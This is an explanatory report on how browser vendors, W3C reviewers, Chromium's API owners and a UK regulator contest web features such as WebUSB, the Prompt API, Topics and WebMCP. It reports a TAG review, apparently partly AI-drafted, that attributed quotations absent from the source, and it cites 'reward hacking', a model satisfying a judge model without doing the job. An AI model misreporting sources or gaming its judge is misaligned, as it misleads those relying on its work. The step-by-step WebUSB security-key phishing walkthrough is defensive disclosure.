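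A vendor's position can change when the proposal changes or when the vendor reconsiders. In April 2026, Newman (2026) told the TAG that Mozilla had moved to "positive" on a proposal under review, and that changes to its tests should address WebKit's concern about dependence on particular devices.

### The second engine

A vendor's refusal matters at the W3C because a specification needs working implementations to become a Recommendation. Under the W3C's proposed *Devices and Sensors Working Group Charter* (2026), every feature would need at least two independent implementations that work alike, one of them on a mobile device. Chrome and Edge share an engine, so they count as one implementation.

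It takes two of the three main browser engine vendors to block a standard. When Google wants a capability and Apple refuses it, Mozilla decides whether it can become a standard, even though far fewer people use Firefox than Chrome or Safari.

The proposed charter lists sixteen specifications for the standards track, and eight of them lack that second engine. These eight, which include Battery Status and a new draft of the Vibration API, ship only in Chromium. Three others, including geolocation, ship in every major engine. If no second engine has shipped the eight by the end of the two-year charter, the group will publish them as "Discontinued Drafts". The W3C would then stop working on them, but Chrome could keep all eight.

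This charter would also give vendors' positions a little more weight. At important stages, the group would have to ask for the views of browser engine vendors that don't take part in it, and allow at least six weeks for a response. It would have to publish a reply to each substantive concern before the specification could advance, but it would not have to agree with the vendor.

Developers also care whether a second engine ships a capability, because a site that depends on a capability in one engine has to turn some visitors away or build the feature twice. When Google's engineers proposed Web Serial, they named refusal by other vendors as the main risk to it. Each engine that ships a capability makes the next more likely to follow, and Mozilla's *ExposureGuidelines* count being the second or third browser to ship a feature as a reason to build it.

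### Bluetooth, USB, MIDI and serial

Four hardware interfaces have caused most of the argument. Web Bluetooth and WebUSB connect a page to devices that use those technologies. Web MIDI is for musical instruments. Web Serial exchanges plain streams of data with things like 3D printers and *microcontrollers*, the small programmable chips popular with hobbyists. Here is where they stood in 2026:

| Interface | Chromium | Firefox | Safari |
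|---|---|---|---|
| Web MIDI | Since 2015 | Since December 2022, desktop only | No |
| Web Bluetooth | Since 2017 | No | No |
| WebUSB | Since 2017 | No | No |
| Web Serial | Since 2021 | Since May 2026, desktop only | No |

Mozilla originally labelled Web Bluetooth, WebUSB and Web Serial "harmful". Its engineers worried that manufacturers had built many devices assuming that only trusted software would connect to them. Mozilla's early security assessment, *WebAPI/Security/WebUSB*, rated the threat from USB access as critical and found no use for it in ordinary web pages.

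Apple's refusal drew wide attention in the summer of 2020. WebKit's developers had published a list of sixteen features that they would not yet implement because of "fingerprinting, security, and other concerns", and wrote that they did not yet see how to resolve them. The list includes all four hardware interfaces and smaller features such as the Battery Status API. It was still on their website in July 2026.

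Critics asked why a permission prompt wouldn't be enough. One, quoted in *Is WebKit Sabotaging the Future of the Open Web?* (2020), pointed out that websites can already ask for a user's location and suggested treating Web Bluetooth the same way.

Martin Thomson and Marcos Cáceres, both then at Mozilla, had addressed this idea two years earlier in *Reexamining Consent* (2018). They wrote that location is unusually easy to explain, so people can understand what they are agreeing to. Other capabilities have consequences that even browser makers have missed. A page with access to the microphone, for example, might estimate a room's temperature from the sound of the computer's fans. A prompt can't explain risks to users if experts learn about them only after researchers publish them. They called it "irresponsible" to use consent to make users responsible for a feature's safety. They wanted browsers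 to limit the damage from a bad choice, and to let people see what a site was doing and stop it.

### WebUSB and security keys

An attack on WebUSB earlier in 2018 had already shown that a prompt may do little to protect people. A *security key* is a small device that people plug in and touch to confirm a login. It is meant to stop *phishing*, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. X41 D-Sec's *How to Protect Against WebUSB U2F Phishing* (2018) explains that the browser checks which website is asking, so a fake site can't get the key to approve a Gmail login.

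Google turned on WebUSB for everyone in September 2017. Five months later, the security researchers Markus Vervier and Michele Orrù showed how to use it to get around the browser's check. Yubico made the key they attacked, and its *Security advisory YSA-2018-02* (2018) sets out the steps. The victim types a password into the fake site, which enters it on the real one. The real site replies with a challenge for the key to sign. Normally, the victim's browser would reject the challenge because it belongs to a different site. With WebUSB, the fake site can send the challenge straight to the key. The key can't check where the challenge came from, so it signs it and the attacker is logged in.

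The victim still had to click "Connect" in a Chrome prompt and touch the key. But someone who thinks they are logging in expects to touch their key, and the prompt contained no warning that connecting the key would remove its protection against phishing.

WebUSB's designers had assumed that operating systems would keep websites away from sensitive devices. Yubico found that they often didn't on Windows and Macs, where it could get past the check on every key it tested, including other manufacturers' keys. On 6 March 2018, Google switched WebUSB off remotely, then turned it back on the next day with a blocklist of known security keys. At the end of May, Chrome 67 blocked whole classes of device, including smart cards, storage drives and the class that covers most security keys.

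Vervier (2018) wrote that there had been no single bug to report, because the problem lay in the design. The episode supports the objectors' main point that a prompt was too weak a gate. It also supports Google's belief that it could fix a mistake quickly once someone found it. But Google was lucky that researchers found this one first. Chrome had been exposing people to it for months, and a blocklist protects only the devices someone has thought to add.

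### The record since then

No large criminal campaign using WebUSB, Web Bluetooth or Web Serial seems to have come to light since. After so many years, that is some evidence of safety, but few people use these interfaces, so criminals have had easier targets. It would also be hard to trace a damaged device back to a website.

Web MIDI has a worse record. For years Chrome let any site use basic MIDI functions without asking the user. Websites began using that access to fingerprint visitors, according to a December 2022 bug report by Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley. Chrome's developers had also blocked a software synthesiser that comes with Windows, because it wasn't robust enough to receive hostile data. Holley concluded from their discussion that they had relied more on MIDI devices being rare than on the devices being safe. He thought this vindicated Mozilla's caution. In 2024, Chrome started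 asking users for permission for all MIDI access.

Abuse has been recorded on the interface that had no prompt, and a serious attack has been demonstrated on one that did. Both are evidence that Mozilla and Apple were not inventing risks, though neither shows that every website with hardware access is dangerous.

### Mozilla changes its mind

Mozilla had a prototype of Web MIDI in 2017 but held it back as unsafe. When Mozilla decided to ship the interface five years later, Holley (2022) explained that it still considered MIDI safe only if the user trusted the site. He argued that people shouldn't have to make that judgement about every page they visit, but that they already make it when they install software.

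When a site requests MIDI access, Firefox asks the user to install a small add-on, which it generates automatically for that site. The extra step is meant to warn people that they are doing something more serious than closing a cookie notice. If the computer has no MIDI device attached, Firefox refuses the request without showing anything, after a random delay of 3 to 13 seconds, so the site can't easily tell whether the user has no device or has said no.

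Web Serial followed in Firefox in May 2026. According to *You can finally control serial devices from Firefox*, Mozilla dropped its opposition after internal discussions. Its assessment of the hardware hadn't changed much. In *Intent to prototype*, Stoll (2025) still described serial devices as generally not "hardened against adversarial input" and gave this as the reason for using the same add-on gate. Users also choose which device a site may reach, and sites can't see a list of the others. According to Mozilla's *Announcing Web Serial Support in Firefox* (2026), the interface is off by default in organisations that manage Firefox centrally.

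Demand played a part. Mozilla said that most people would never use Web Serial, but that its community of "builders and tinkerers" wanted it. Mozilla worked with the electronics company Adafruit, whose customers can use Web Serial to load software onto their boards.

Mozilla's refusal delayed the capability in Firefox and led to a stricter gate there. It is unclear whether that gate is much safer. The add-on message explains more than an ordinary prompt, but it still relies on people reading it, which Thomson and Cáceres warned against. A study comparing what users understand from each would help settle this.

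The change also reopened the question of whether Web Serial should become a standard. When Stoll announced the prototype, a colleague asked whether anyone was moving Web Serial to "an actual standards body", now that it had more than one implementation. By April 2026, Stoll had reported that Mozilla was trying to take it to the WHATWG. At the W3C, Web Serial, WebUSB and Web Bluetooth are still Community Group drafts, although people often call them standards, as Conffab's *Web Serial* (2025) does.

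### Is Apple protecting its App Store?

Apple earns commission on many App Store sales, and some developers would skip the store if websites could do everything that apps can. *Should The Web Expose Hardware Capabilities?* (Smashing Magazine, 2021) describes critics who accuse Apple of slowing the web down and call Safari "the new IE", after Microsoft's once-dominant Internet Explorer. They object partly to Apple's rule that iPhone browsers must use its WebKit engine. Someone who needs WebUSB on a Mac can install Chrome, but on an iPhone Apple's refusal to support it has applied in every browser.

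Cáceres, then at Mozilla, replied to the charge in July 2020. He said Mozilla wouldn't implement these interfaces either, also to protect its users' privacy and security. This was a strong answer because Mozilla had no app store close to the scale of Apple's to protect. He now works for Apple and is still wary of powerful capabilities, so his employer's interests probably don't explain his views.

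The answer has weakened since, because Mozilla has now shipped two of the interfaces on Apple's list with a gate that Apple could copy. WebKit has also shown little public interest in a compromise. Hamilton (2022) asked in *(Anti Tracking) Unsupported API's Compromise Request* whether there was a middle ground, and WebKit closed the request as "invalid". A bug tracker may have been the wrong place to ask, but WebKit hadn't offered a compromise elsewhere either, despite two years of criticism.

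A commercial motive explains only part of the list. It's hard to see how keeping the battery level from websites sells more apps. Google also has a commercial interest in adding capabilities, because it makes money from the web and benefits when people do more there. Apple's privacy reasons can be both sincere and profitable. Critics have a better target in the iPhone engine rule, because it stops users from deciding whose judgement to trust.

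### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google abandoned Web Environment Integrity before it reached the public. The capability would have let a website ask for proof that a visitor was using a genuine device and browser. The browser would get a signed statement from an outside party, such as the maker of the phone's operating system, and pass it to the site. Google's engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in games.

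Opponents feared that sites would use it to shut people out. A bank or video service could refuse anyone with an unusual browser, a modified phone or an operating system that no approved company would vouch for. The engineers had considered this and suggested that browsers might withhold the statement from a share of requests so that sites couldn't require it, but this didn't reassure many people.

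Mozilla opposed the proposal, as did the makers of Brave and Vivaldi, which are built on Chromium. Angry comments filled the project's GitHub page. In November 2023, Google said it had heard the feedback and that the Chrome team was no longer considering the idea. Google kept a narrower version for web content embedded in Android apps.

We can't separate the effect of the vendors' refusals from that of the public anger, but the proposal was vulnerable to both. Google had a prototype, but no websites depended on it. Few users wanted it, whereas hobbyists were asking for Web Serial. Sites would also have gained much less from it if Firefox and Safari users couldn't supply the proof. A site would have had to either admit those visitors unchecked, leaving an easy route for bots, or turn them away and lose them as customers.

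### When a refusal works

A capability can survive in Chromium if it's useful to one person with one browser. A commenter on LWN, a technology news site, describes changing the settings on an electric bike's motor through a website that needs Web Serial, a job they expected to do only once every five to ten years. Opening Chrome for this is a small nuisance, so Mozilla lost few users by refusing Web Serial, the website's author lost few visitors by requiring it, and neither had to give in.

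Google can also keep extending an interface that its rivals reject. The review form for its 2023 proposal to add more Bluetooth devices to Web Serial listed Apple's and Mozilla's opposition under major unresolved issues, and also gave a date for the Chrome experiment (W3C, *Bluetooth RFCOMM in Web Serial API*). That August, Appelquist wrote that WebUSB's lack of support from several parties still concerned the TAG, even as he closed the review of a change that the group considered an improvement. In November 2026, the news site Web Standards reported that Chrome 158 had brought WebHID, another interface on Apple's list, to Android.

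A vendor's refusal fails more completely when popular sites stop working without the capability. Mozilla copied the `-webkit-` prefixes for this reason. It also added Encrypted Media Extensions, despite disliking DRM, because its users would otherwise have needed another browser to watch films. A small market share is a serious weakness in such cases, because users blame the browser and leave.

A browser vendor can refuse a capability more easily when there is an alternative. Google once promoted Native Client, a way of running fast compiled programs in Chrome. Mozilla refused it and developed a technique that worked with ordinary JavaScript. This led to WebAssembly, which all the major browsers adopted in 2017, and Google then retired Native Client for websites. Something similar may be happening with motion sensors. Chromium has separate interfaces for the accelerometer and gyroscope, but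 every major engine supports an older interface that reports a device's movement. The proposed W3C charter would add new features to the older interface and stop adding them to the separate ones.

One vendor's refusal is most likely to keep a capability off the web if sites need nearly all their visitors to have it, or if developers can get what they want another way. Refusing early, before sites depend on the capability, also helps. On iPhones, Apple's refusal can keep a capability from users even when Google and Mozilla both support it.

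By these tests, WebKit's opposition probably won't keep WebMCP off the web. A shop doesn't need every browser to support it, because it can offer tools to agents in Chrome and leave its ordinary pages as they are for everyone else. Agents in other browsers can still read those pages, so Apple can refuse without breaking any sites, but shops also lose little by ignoring the refusal. If WebMCP makes agents as much cheaper to run as its supporters expect, Chromium's users alone may be a large enough market. Apple and Mozilla together could still keep it from becoming a Recommendation, because that would require support from a second engine.

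## What stops a vendor from shipping over objections?

Chromium's API owners must approve every new feature, so they can keep a capability out of Chrome, which neither the W3C nor a rival vendor can do. The API owners work on a project that Google leads, so the protection they offer depends on how hard they question a feature that outsiders have criticised.

### Three approvals and a form

An Intent to Ship is a form with entries for the TAG review, Mozilla's and WebKit's positions, web developers' views, and the risk that the feature will behave differently in different browsers. Engineers have to seek these opinions, but the request can pass even if the entries read "negative". An API owner approves the request by replying "LGTM", short for "looks good to me".

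Mozilla's rules also allow a feature to ship over objections. Mozilla wants its engineers to show that nobody objects to a feature's release, but it allows exceptions if they consult Firefox's technical leaders. It may also ask for extra safeguards, such as a plan for withdrawing the feature.

The forms for the earlier stages can contain very little about other browser vendors' views. An entry of "no signal" can mean either that nobody asked the vendors or that they didn't answer. When Google's engineers wanted to prototype the Prompt API, which gives websites access to a language model in the browser, Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* recorded "no signal" from both Mozilla and WebKit. The engineers hadn't asked for their views and thought it better to wait until an origin trial. When they requested the trial, Chromium's form still had "no signal" for both, with links to the requests for their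 positions.

Origin trials have limits so that sites don't come to depend on experiments, as they did with vendor prefixes. A first trial normally lasts up to six Chrome releases. Engineers can request extensions of up to three releases at a time, but they have to show progress in areas such as the specification and its tests. Chrome also turns a trial off if more than 0.5% of all Chrome page loads use the feature. Sites' tokens expire, so developers know they need a fallback. WebMCP's trial follows the same general rules.

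The Prompt API's trial started with Chrome 139 in August 2025. It was due to end with Chrome 144 but was extended to 147. Google released the feature to everyone in 148, so sites in the trial never lost access to it. The limits on trials stop an experiment from becoming permanent by accident, but the API owners can still approve a permanent release.

### A language model for any website

With the Prompt API, a site can use the browser's model in two lines of JavaScript:

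```js
const session = await LanguageModel.create();
const summary = await session.prompt('Sum up this review: ' + review);
```

The model in Chrome is Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the user's device. A page can send it text, images or audio, and can require the answer to follow a set structure. According to MDN's *Prompt API*, private data can stay on the device, the model works offline, and the developer doesn't have to pay an AI company for each request. A page can start a session only if the user has interacted with it recently, but a click anywhere on the page is a much weaker check than a permission prompt.

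The Prompt API comes from the same Community Group as WebMCP and, unlike WebMCP, has been through every stage of Chrome's release process. It isn't strictly an agent-facing capability, because the site uses the model instead of the model using the site.

### A review that the TAG withdrew

Denicola, then the Google engineer in charge of the design, asked the TAG for an early review in May 2025 (Denicola, 2025). W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025), the public record of the review, shows that members disagreed from the start. Martin Thomson worried that browser makers would use their market share to spread their own models. Christian Liebel thought the feature was good and necessary, and said he would rather trust a model on his device than one on somebody's server.

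Xiaocheng Hu asked what *interoperability* (a feature working the same way in every browser) could mean for a model that may answer the same prompt differently each time. Thomson asked how anyone would write a test for it. Hu suggested using a second model as the judge. Thomson objected that this could lead to "reward hacking", in which a system learns to satisfy the judge without doing the job properly.

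The TAG posted a critical review on 26 August. Denicola replied the same day that it attributed quotations to the explainer that didn't appear there. The review also included a complaint that the API had no way to specify the structure of an answer, although the explainer had a section on that. Denicola suspected that an AI had written parts of the review. According to the TAG's minutes from two weeks earlier, the draft looked like ChatGPT's work. On 27 August, the TAG apologised, withdrew the review and began again. It accepted full responsibility but didn't explain how the errors had got in.

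The second review took until November, when the origin trial was already three months old. Cáceres reported that the TAG encouraged further exploration but had not reached consensus, and listed its members' concerns:

- Developers may write prompts that suit one model and get worse results from another.
- Independent browser makers may be unable to afford a licence for a competitive model. TAG members disagreed about whether that would be acceptable.
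- A wealthy site could save money by making its visitors' devices do its computing.
- Two sites could watch the progress of a model download and work out that they had the same visitor.
- The word "quota" was a misleading name for the amount of text the model can consider at once.
- Sites could adjust two settings that control how varied the answers are, but not every model uses the same settings.

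This version of the review was more careful. Denicola had rejected the first review's point about abuse of users' computing power by citing a section of a related specification. The TAG had now read that section and explained that it dealt with a different problem, interference between simultaneous uses of the model.

### "Issues addressed"

Deepti Bogadi of the Chrome team posted the request to ship on 1 April 2026, listing the TAG review status as "Issues addressed". Rick Byers, one of the API owners, found fourteen issues in the specification's repository based on the TAG's comments, all open and with little response. He asked the engineers to sort them into those they had dealt with, those that could wait, and those they disagreed with (Chromium).

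Mike Wasserman of the Chrome team answered that Google had already done this internally. The engineers had given priority to anything they couldn't fix after release without breaking sites, and they still had to respond to the TAG on the rest. An email by Levin (2026), another API owner, includes a copy of the thread, which lists the three problems they had considered serious enough to block the release. Two came from the TAG: the name "quota", which the engineers had changed in February, and the two disputed settings, which they had left out of the version for websites. The third was a bug in how the API counted the model's input.

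"Issues addressed" was therefore accurate for two of the fourteen issues. Chromium's form for Device Bound Session Credentials had left out the TAG's unfavourable verdict. This form mentioned the TAG's criticism but overstated how much the engineers had done about it. Byers caught the problem both times, which supports having API owners who check, but similar problems could go unnoticed in requests he doesn't read.

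The API owners also asked useful questions about the tests and the explainer. Most of the shared public tests appeared to be failing. Wasserman explained that nearly all the failures happened because the test system timed out before the model had downloaded. He ran the tests himself and reported that 90 of the 95 covering the planned release passed. Vladimir Levin couldn't tell from the explainer exactly what Google was going to release, because it still described the proposal as an early sketch and included features planned for later. Wasserman promised to update it.

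Mike Taylor approved the request on 3 April, before any of these exchanges. Levin and Byers approved it on 8 April, one week after Bogadi's post.

### Why the API owners said yes

Byers thought many of the TAG's issues described dangers inherent in putting language models on the web, which engineers could learn about only by releasing something and improving it. He considered it fine to disagree with the TAG, particularly as its own members hadn't agreed. He was also reassured that Google and Microsoft had worked on two versions of the API with different models, and he believed developers wanted it. Levin agreed that Chrome should release something like this, but he was a little worried about the stability of the design.

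Existing developer practice gave their position some support. Denicola notes in *builtin ai api design* that most tools for prompting language models now use the same format, a series of messages marked as coming from the user, the assistant or the system. A browser interface could use this format regardless of which model answered.

Byers later compared the problem to differences in browser speed. Browsers don't all run a page equally fast, and no standard requires them to. Their makers compete on performance but cooperate on *benchmarks*, shared tests that measure it. Byers hoped they would do the same with language models, though he said he could be wrong.

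The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a slow page still shows the right price, while a weaker model may get it wrong. Public benchmarks would help developers measure how often that happens, but no agreed set existed when Byers gave his approval. Two days earlier, he had asked about one, and Wasserman had told him that Google had no formal public discussion of it yet.

Byers also argued against waiting. According to CyberInsider, he warned that if the web couldn't support "agentic computing", people and businesses might move to closed chatbot apps. That is a serious reason to do something about AI on the web, but it isn't evidence that this design was ready in April.

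### Mozilla and WebKit

Mozilla's position was already "negative" when Bogadi posted the request. Taylor noted that Google hadn't heard from Mozilla in about a year. Google's engineers asked for an update, and Mozilla's Jake Archibald replied with a long rebuttal.

According to CyberInsider, his main objection was that developers would adapt their prompts to the quirks of Google's model. He gave the example of small changes he had made to a prompt to get the right tone. Another model, even a better one, might do worse with the adjusted prompt. Developers would then check which model a visitor had and write separate code for each, much as they once did for different browsers. Browser makers would also find it risky to switch to a new model.

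Archibald also objected to the conditions of use. Google requires developers who use the API to accept its Generative AI Prohibited Uses Policy, which prohibits some legal content. If a visitor types something forbidden into a site's text box, it isn't clear whether the visitor, the site or Google is responsible. In *Lazy and Prompt*, Ott (2026) repeats another critic's comparison of this requirement to attaching Google Maps' terms and conditions to a browser's location feature. Denicola, who had left Google by then, supported the release but agreed that the policy didn't suit a web interface and that Google probably couldn't enforce it.

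The claim that web developers were "strongly positive" also drew criticism. Ott found that Google's GitHub issue asking for expressions of interest had received two replies in seven months. Google surveyed people who had chosen to join its trial and didn't report how many answered. A Google engineer, Reilly Grant, conceded that the team had "dropped the ball" on publishing developers' feedback. Developers who were interested in the API could also oppose it. In *small language models in the browser*, the developer Rupert (2026) says he enjoyed building prototypes with the API, but he agrees with Mozilla and wants users to be able to choose their own model.

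WebKit's position is harder to date. The April request listed it as "no signal" and linked to a request for a position that had been open since Google prepared its trial. Around the end of April, after the API owners had approved the release, Apple's Maciej Stachowiak warned that sites could become dependent on one model's quirks and asked what Google would do if that happened. His comment didn't by itself set WebKit's official position, but on 7 May Ott described WebKit as explicitly opposed, and MDN now carries a warning that two browser vendors oppose the feature.

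"No signal" may therefore have been accurate on the day, but WebKit could have responded at any time during the trial. If a vendor waits until the last month to object, the API owners can reasonably say they had nothing from it to consider.

### Edge drops out

Alex Russell, an API owner who works on Microsoft's Edge, had missed the three approvals. On 30 April he apologised for being late and asked Google to turn the feature off remotely and return to a trial (Chromium). Microsoft's tests with a different model had made him doubt that sites using images and audio would work in both browsers. He also thought updates to the model could break sites that relied on it, and saw little public evidence that developers were asking for the feature.

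Grant replied that sites could already check whether a model handled images or a particular language. He didn't want sites to choose the model, because users would then have to store a separate large file for the model each site chose. He was also reluctant to reveal the model's version, since developers might use it to exclude people.

A feature that takes a week to release can take much longer to withdraw. Russell thought there were still a few hours before Google finalized the contents of Chrome 148. Byers told him that some users had received it the week before and that everyone would have it within days. He explained that Google keeps the remote switch for emergencies, and that turning the feature off would carry its own risk because nobody had recently tested Chrome without it.

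Russell then announced that Edge would keep the feature off by default. The April request had said that Edge would ship it, and Byers had mentioned the two companies' cooperation among his reasons for approving. Russell wanted Google to see how sites coped with the next model change before making the API permanent. Grant answered that the trial had already been through one such change, and that it had too few users for the team to learn much more. Both had a point, but a model change can do more harm outside a trial, because ordinary sites haven't agreed to put up with changes and their owners may not find out that their prompts have stopped working.

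### What changed after the release

The API owners discussed the criticism at two meetings, and on 22 May Byers wrote on their behalf that there was "significant cause for concern" about interoperability. They asked what the Chrome team could deliver in the next three to six months. They wanted an open set of tests based on real uses, and an open-source version of the model software for smaller browser makers. They also wanted Google to share what it learned whenever a new model caused problems, and to accept that improving interoperability might mean breaking sites. Byers had pointed out earlier that Chrome once broke Gmail's mobile site to correct an old quirk.

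These were sensible requests, but they would have carried more weight in April, when the API owners could have made them conditions of approval.

The Community Group also took up some of the objections. On 28 May it agreed to experiment with named settings such as "precise" and "creative" in place of the numbers the TAG had criticised (W3C). Each browser maker could decide how its model should produce the named effect. Google already had these settings in a new origin trial.

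At the same meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla suggested that each browser could download one of several models, so that no site could count on any particular one. Grant liked the idea but didn't know how it would work in practice. He ruled out letting sites choose, because a site could identify people by checking which models they had.

On 11 June the group responded to Mozilla's complaint about terms of use by resolving that the specification should require a "permissively licensed" model, supplied by the browser or the device's operating system (W3C). But it left the criteria for later. Gemini Nano is subject to Google's policy, so Chrome might not comply with the specification its own engineers helped to write if the criteria are strict, while loose criteria would not address Mozilla's complaint.

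### Topics

Three years earlier, Google had released the Topics API against broader opposition. It was part of Privacy Sandbox, Google's set of replacements for third-party cookies. Each week, Chrome inferred a person's main topics of interest, such as "fitness" or "travel", from the sites they visited. An advertising company could ask for up to three of these topics, one from each of the last three weeks. Chrome substituted a random topic 5% of the time so that no single answer proved anything about the person. A company could learn a topic only if the person had visited a site about it where the company was present.

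In its first review, in January 2023, the TAG told Google that it didn't want the Topics proposal to go any further, because the browser would be sharing information from people's browsing history with sites that had no right to it. Mozilla and WebKit also opposed the proposal. Google replied that Topics revealed far less than third-party cookies did, which was true. But the critics were comparing it with Firefox and Safari, which already restricted those cookies and offered advertisers no such substitute.

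Google began releasing Topics in Chrome 115 in July 2023. In October 2025 it announced that it would retire both Topics and First-Party Sets because of low adoption. The opposition may have reduced adoption of Topics, because advertisers had less reason to invest in a system that worked in only one browser engine. But they also had reason to ignore Topics because Chrome still supported third-party cookies, which gave them more information.

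### A regulator with the power to delay

Google kept third-party cookies partly because of a regulator. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating the Privacy Sandbox in January 2021. It was concerned that without them, rival advertising companies would lose the data they relied on, while Google would still have plenty from its own services.

In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google promised not to design the new system in a way that favoured its own advertising business, and to consult the CMA while developing it. An independent trustee would monitor compliance. Most importantly, Google had to give notice and wait at least 60 days before removing third-party cookies, and the CMA could extend the wait to 120 days. If the CMA still wasn't satisfied, it could reopen its investigation and try to block the change.

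That power to delay seems to have mattered. When Google postponed the removal in April 2024, it said the CMA needed enough time to examine the evidence. Three months later Google dropped the plan to remove the cookies for everyone, and in October 2025 the CMA released Google from the commitments because they were no longer necessary.

The commitments did not stop Google from releasing Topics while they were in force. The waiting period applied to the removal of cookies, because that step was most likely to harm Google's competitors. The TAG's concerns about Topics were mainly about privacy, while the CMA's role was to protect competition. These aims sometimes conflicted, since a delay that helped rival advertisers also kept tracking cookies in Chrome longer.

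Legal power can therefore stop a browser vendor when the W3C's reviewers can't. But someone has to make that power apply to the right decision, and the body that holds it will use it for the purposes set by law. The CMA also started from a strong position, because Google chose to offer commitments rather than fight a competition case. A regulator worried about a new interface for language models might have no such case to settle.

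### Details, timing and reputation

The objections to the Prompt API improved some of its details. Without the TAG, websites would probably have had to use an API with a misleading name and two settings that didn't suit every model. Later criticism led to the licence rule and the API owners' four requests, though these were still plans in June.

Chrome shipped the feature on schedule in release 148, the version given in the form that Bogadi posted on 1 April. The delay affected Edge and came from one of Chromium's own API owners.

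Google's reputation also suffered, although it's hard to say how much. Ott contrasts the Prompt API with another feature in Chrome 148, which lets pages delay loading videos until they are needed. A small team led by a Squarespace engineer proposed that feature and won support from the developers of all three major browser engines. Ott wrote that this should have been the story of the release. Many web developers agreed, but they can't easily act on it while most of their visitors use Chrome.

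No objection changed the central choices. The browser still picks the model, sites still can't see which version they are getting, and Google's policy still applied at the time of the release. This is partly because Google's engineers decided what should block the release by asking which problems they couldn't fix later without breaking sites. A bad name is one such problem, because thousands of pages may soon contain it. Engineers can always add protections later against sites that use visitors' electricity or recognise them by a download, so those problems don't block a release under this test. The test works well for keeping an interface tidy, but it allows releases that can harm users before a fix arrives.

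## What have these mechanisms done about WebMCP so far?

Engineers from Microsoft and Google published the first explainer for WebMCP on 13 August 2025. They opened it by promising tools that both "AI agents and assistive technologies" could use. The Web Machine Learning Community Group discussed the proposal within five days, as its chair, Kostiainen, told the group's mailing list. A new charter covering WebMCP took effect on 25 September, according to W3C (2025). WebMCP was therefore part of a W3C group's chartered work six weeks after it became public, and no W3C Member had needed to vote on it.

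Apple had also commented by then, asking for more neutral names. At the same September meeting, a representative of the retailer Target said its senior leaders were interested in WebMCP.

### The TAG's first look

The group met the TAG on 11 November 2025, during the W3C's annual conference in Kobe. Following the TAG's guidance, the group resolved to keep developing WebMCP as a "high-level API" and to coordinate with a separate Community Group on any new protocols. In W3C minutes from a month later, Kostiainen recalled that the TAG's strongest concern was that MCP might not last. He reported that Anthropic had since moved MCP to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation. The move settled who would look after MCP but couldn't show that people would still use it in ten years.

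Participants in Kobe also decided against having agents read tool descriptions from *ARIA*, a set of HTML attributes that developers already use to tell screen readers what the parts of a page do. The group was concerned that sites might start writing their ARIA for agents and make their pages worse for people who depend on it.

They also agreed that WebMCP needed a *threat model*, an account of who might attack it and how, before they could decide when a browser should ask for the user's consent. In December, Johann Hofmann of Google suggested that the specification could simply require agents to get consent. Brandon Walderman of Microsoft worried that a browser extension might skip the check. The group then began turning the explainer into a draft specification, and in January 2026 it resolved to pursue a declarative form to complement the imperative one (W3C minutes).

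### February's early preview

On 9 February, Chrome's engineers announced that developers could test WebMCP behind a flag in Chrome 146. Tom Jones, a subscriber to the mailing list, replied 36 minutes later, complaining that the explainer showed no sign of a security review and predicting a "privacy nightmare" (Chromium, *Ready for Developer Testing*, 2026). Hofmann answered that Chrome's security team and the Community Group were working on the problems, and that Google would involve the TAG in due course. He added that this was an early prototype, not a request to ship. Within a day, Simone Onofri announced that WebMCP was on the agenda of the W3C's Security Interest Group for 17 February.

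The announcement drew attention to how little the draft specification included about security. Di Maio, who had complained about the empty security section, offered text for it and for the empty accessibility section. She objected, in a message Ramos quoted, to people selling security tools for "a threat model that does not yet exist".

Supporters thought the greater risk was leaving developers out. Brosset (2026) wrote in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps* that agents were already using websites, and that his colleagues on Microsoft Edge wanted to keep developers "in the loop" as well as users. He asked people to test WebMCP with real tasks and report what they found.

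### A trial approved in three days

The Community Group resolved on 14 May to start asking other W3C groups for early reviews. It still had no draft threat model, according to W3C. Google's engineers requested an origin trial the next day.

In the request, the engineers listed "no signal" from both Mozilla and WebKit and promised a TAG review "before shipping". They rated the risk of other browsers never adopting WebMCP as low, because it would add to what browser extensions do and users of other browsers would lose little. Mike Taylor, one of Blink's API owners, approved the trial on 18 May for Chrome 149 to 156. That was two releases more than a first trial normally gets, but Chrome was about to start releasing every two weeks, so he calculated that the trial would still fit within six months (Chromium).

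The form also listed Chrome 157 as the version that would ship WebMCP. If that schedule held, sites would go straight from the trial to the full release, as they had with the Prompt API. Everyone had followed the rules, which allow an engineer to start a trial before any outside reviewer has given an opinion.

### Three events on 11 June

WebKit's opposition, the Community Group's approval of its review materials and the start of the TAG's review are all dated 11 June 2026. Marcos Cáceres filed the TAG request himself, late on 10 June California time. He wrote that someone had proposed adding WebMCP to a Working Group's charter and that the TAG should hurry because of the "significant architectural impact".

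Cáceres's filing probably brought the review forward by only two weeks, though it could look like an attempt by an Apple employee to get WebKit's objections heard before Google and Microsoft had prepared their case. The Community Group resolved on 25 June to request a review, and Philippe Le Hégaret of the W3C staff had backed Cáceres's request two days earlier, citing strong interest from industry (W3C TAG).

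### WebKit would repair the page instead

*Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes a comment in which Mike Wyrzykowski set out WebKit's case. He argued that if an agent struggles to use a site, something is missing from the page's *semantics*, the code that identifies what each element is for. He wants browser makers to fill the gap in HTML and ARIA, where people, screen readers and agents would all benefit. He regards an agent acting for someone as "in effect, assistive technology", which should use the site as its user would and get no special treatment from it.

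If an agent can't work the lamp shop's pop-up calendar, someone using only a keyboard probably can't either. With `placeOrder`, the agent no longer needs the calendar, but the keyboard user is still stuck. The shop also loses a reason to fix the calendar, because orders from agents are coming in.

In *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, Osman (2026) fears that a page's labels will slowly become wrong without anyone noticing, because the WebMCP tool still works. He thinks this could easily happen, since the `addToCart` tool in WebMCP's own documentation contacts the shop's server directly and never touches the page. He writes that separate "accessible versions" of websites deteriorated in the same way once they stopped being the main version.

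Osman agrees with most of WebKit's position but thinks better semantics have limits. An agent can identify the origin field, date picker and passenger selector on a well-built page, but no label describes the whole task, such as booking a family's August flight from Berlin to Amsterdam. He would allow imperative tools if each had to correspond to real controls that people can also use. He admits that a browser could check only whether those controls exist, not whether they are any good.

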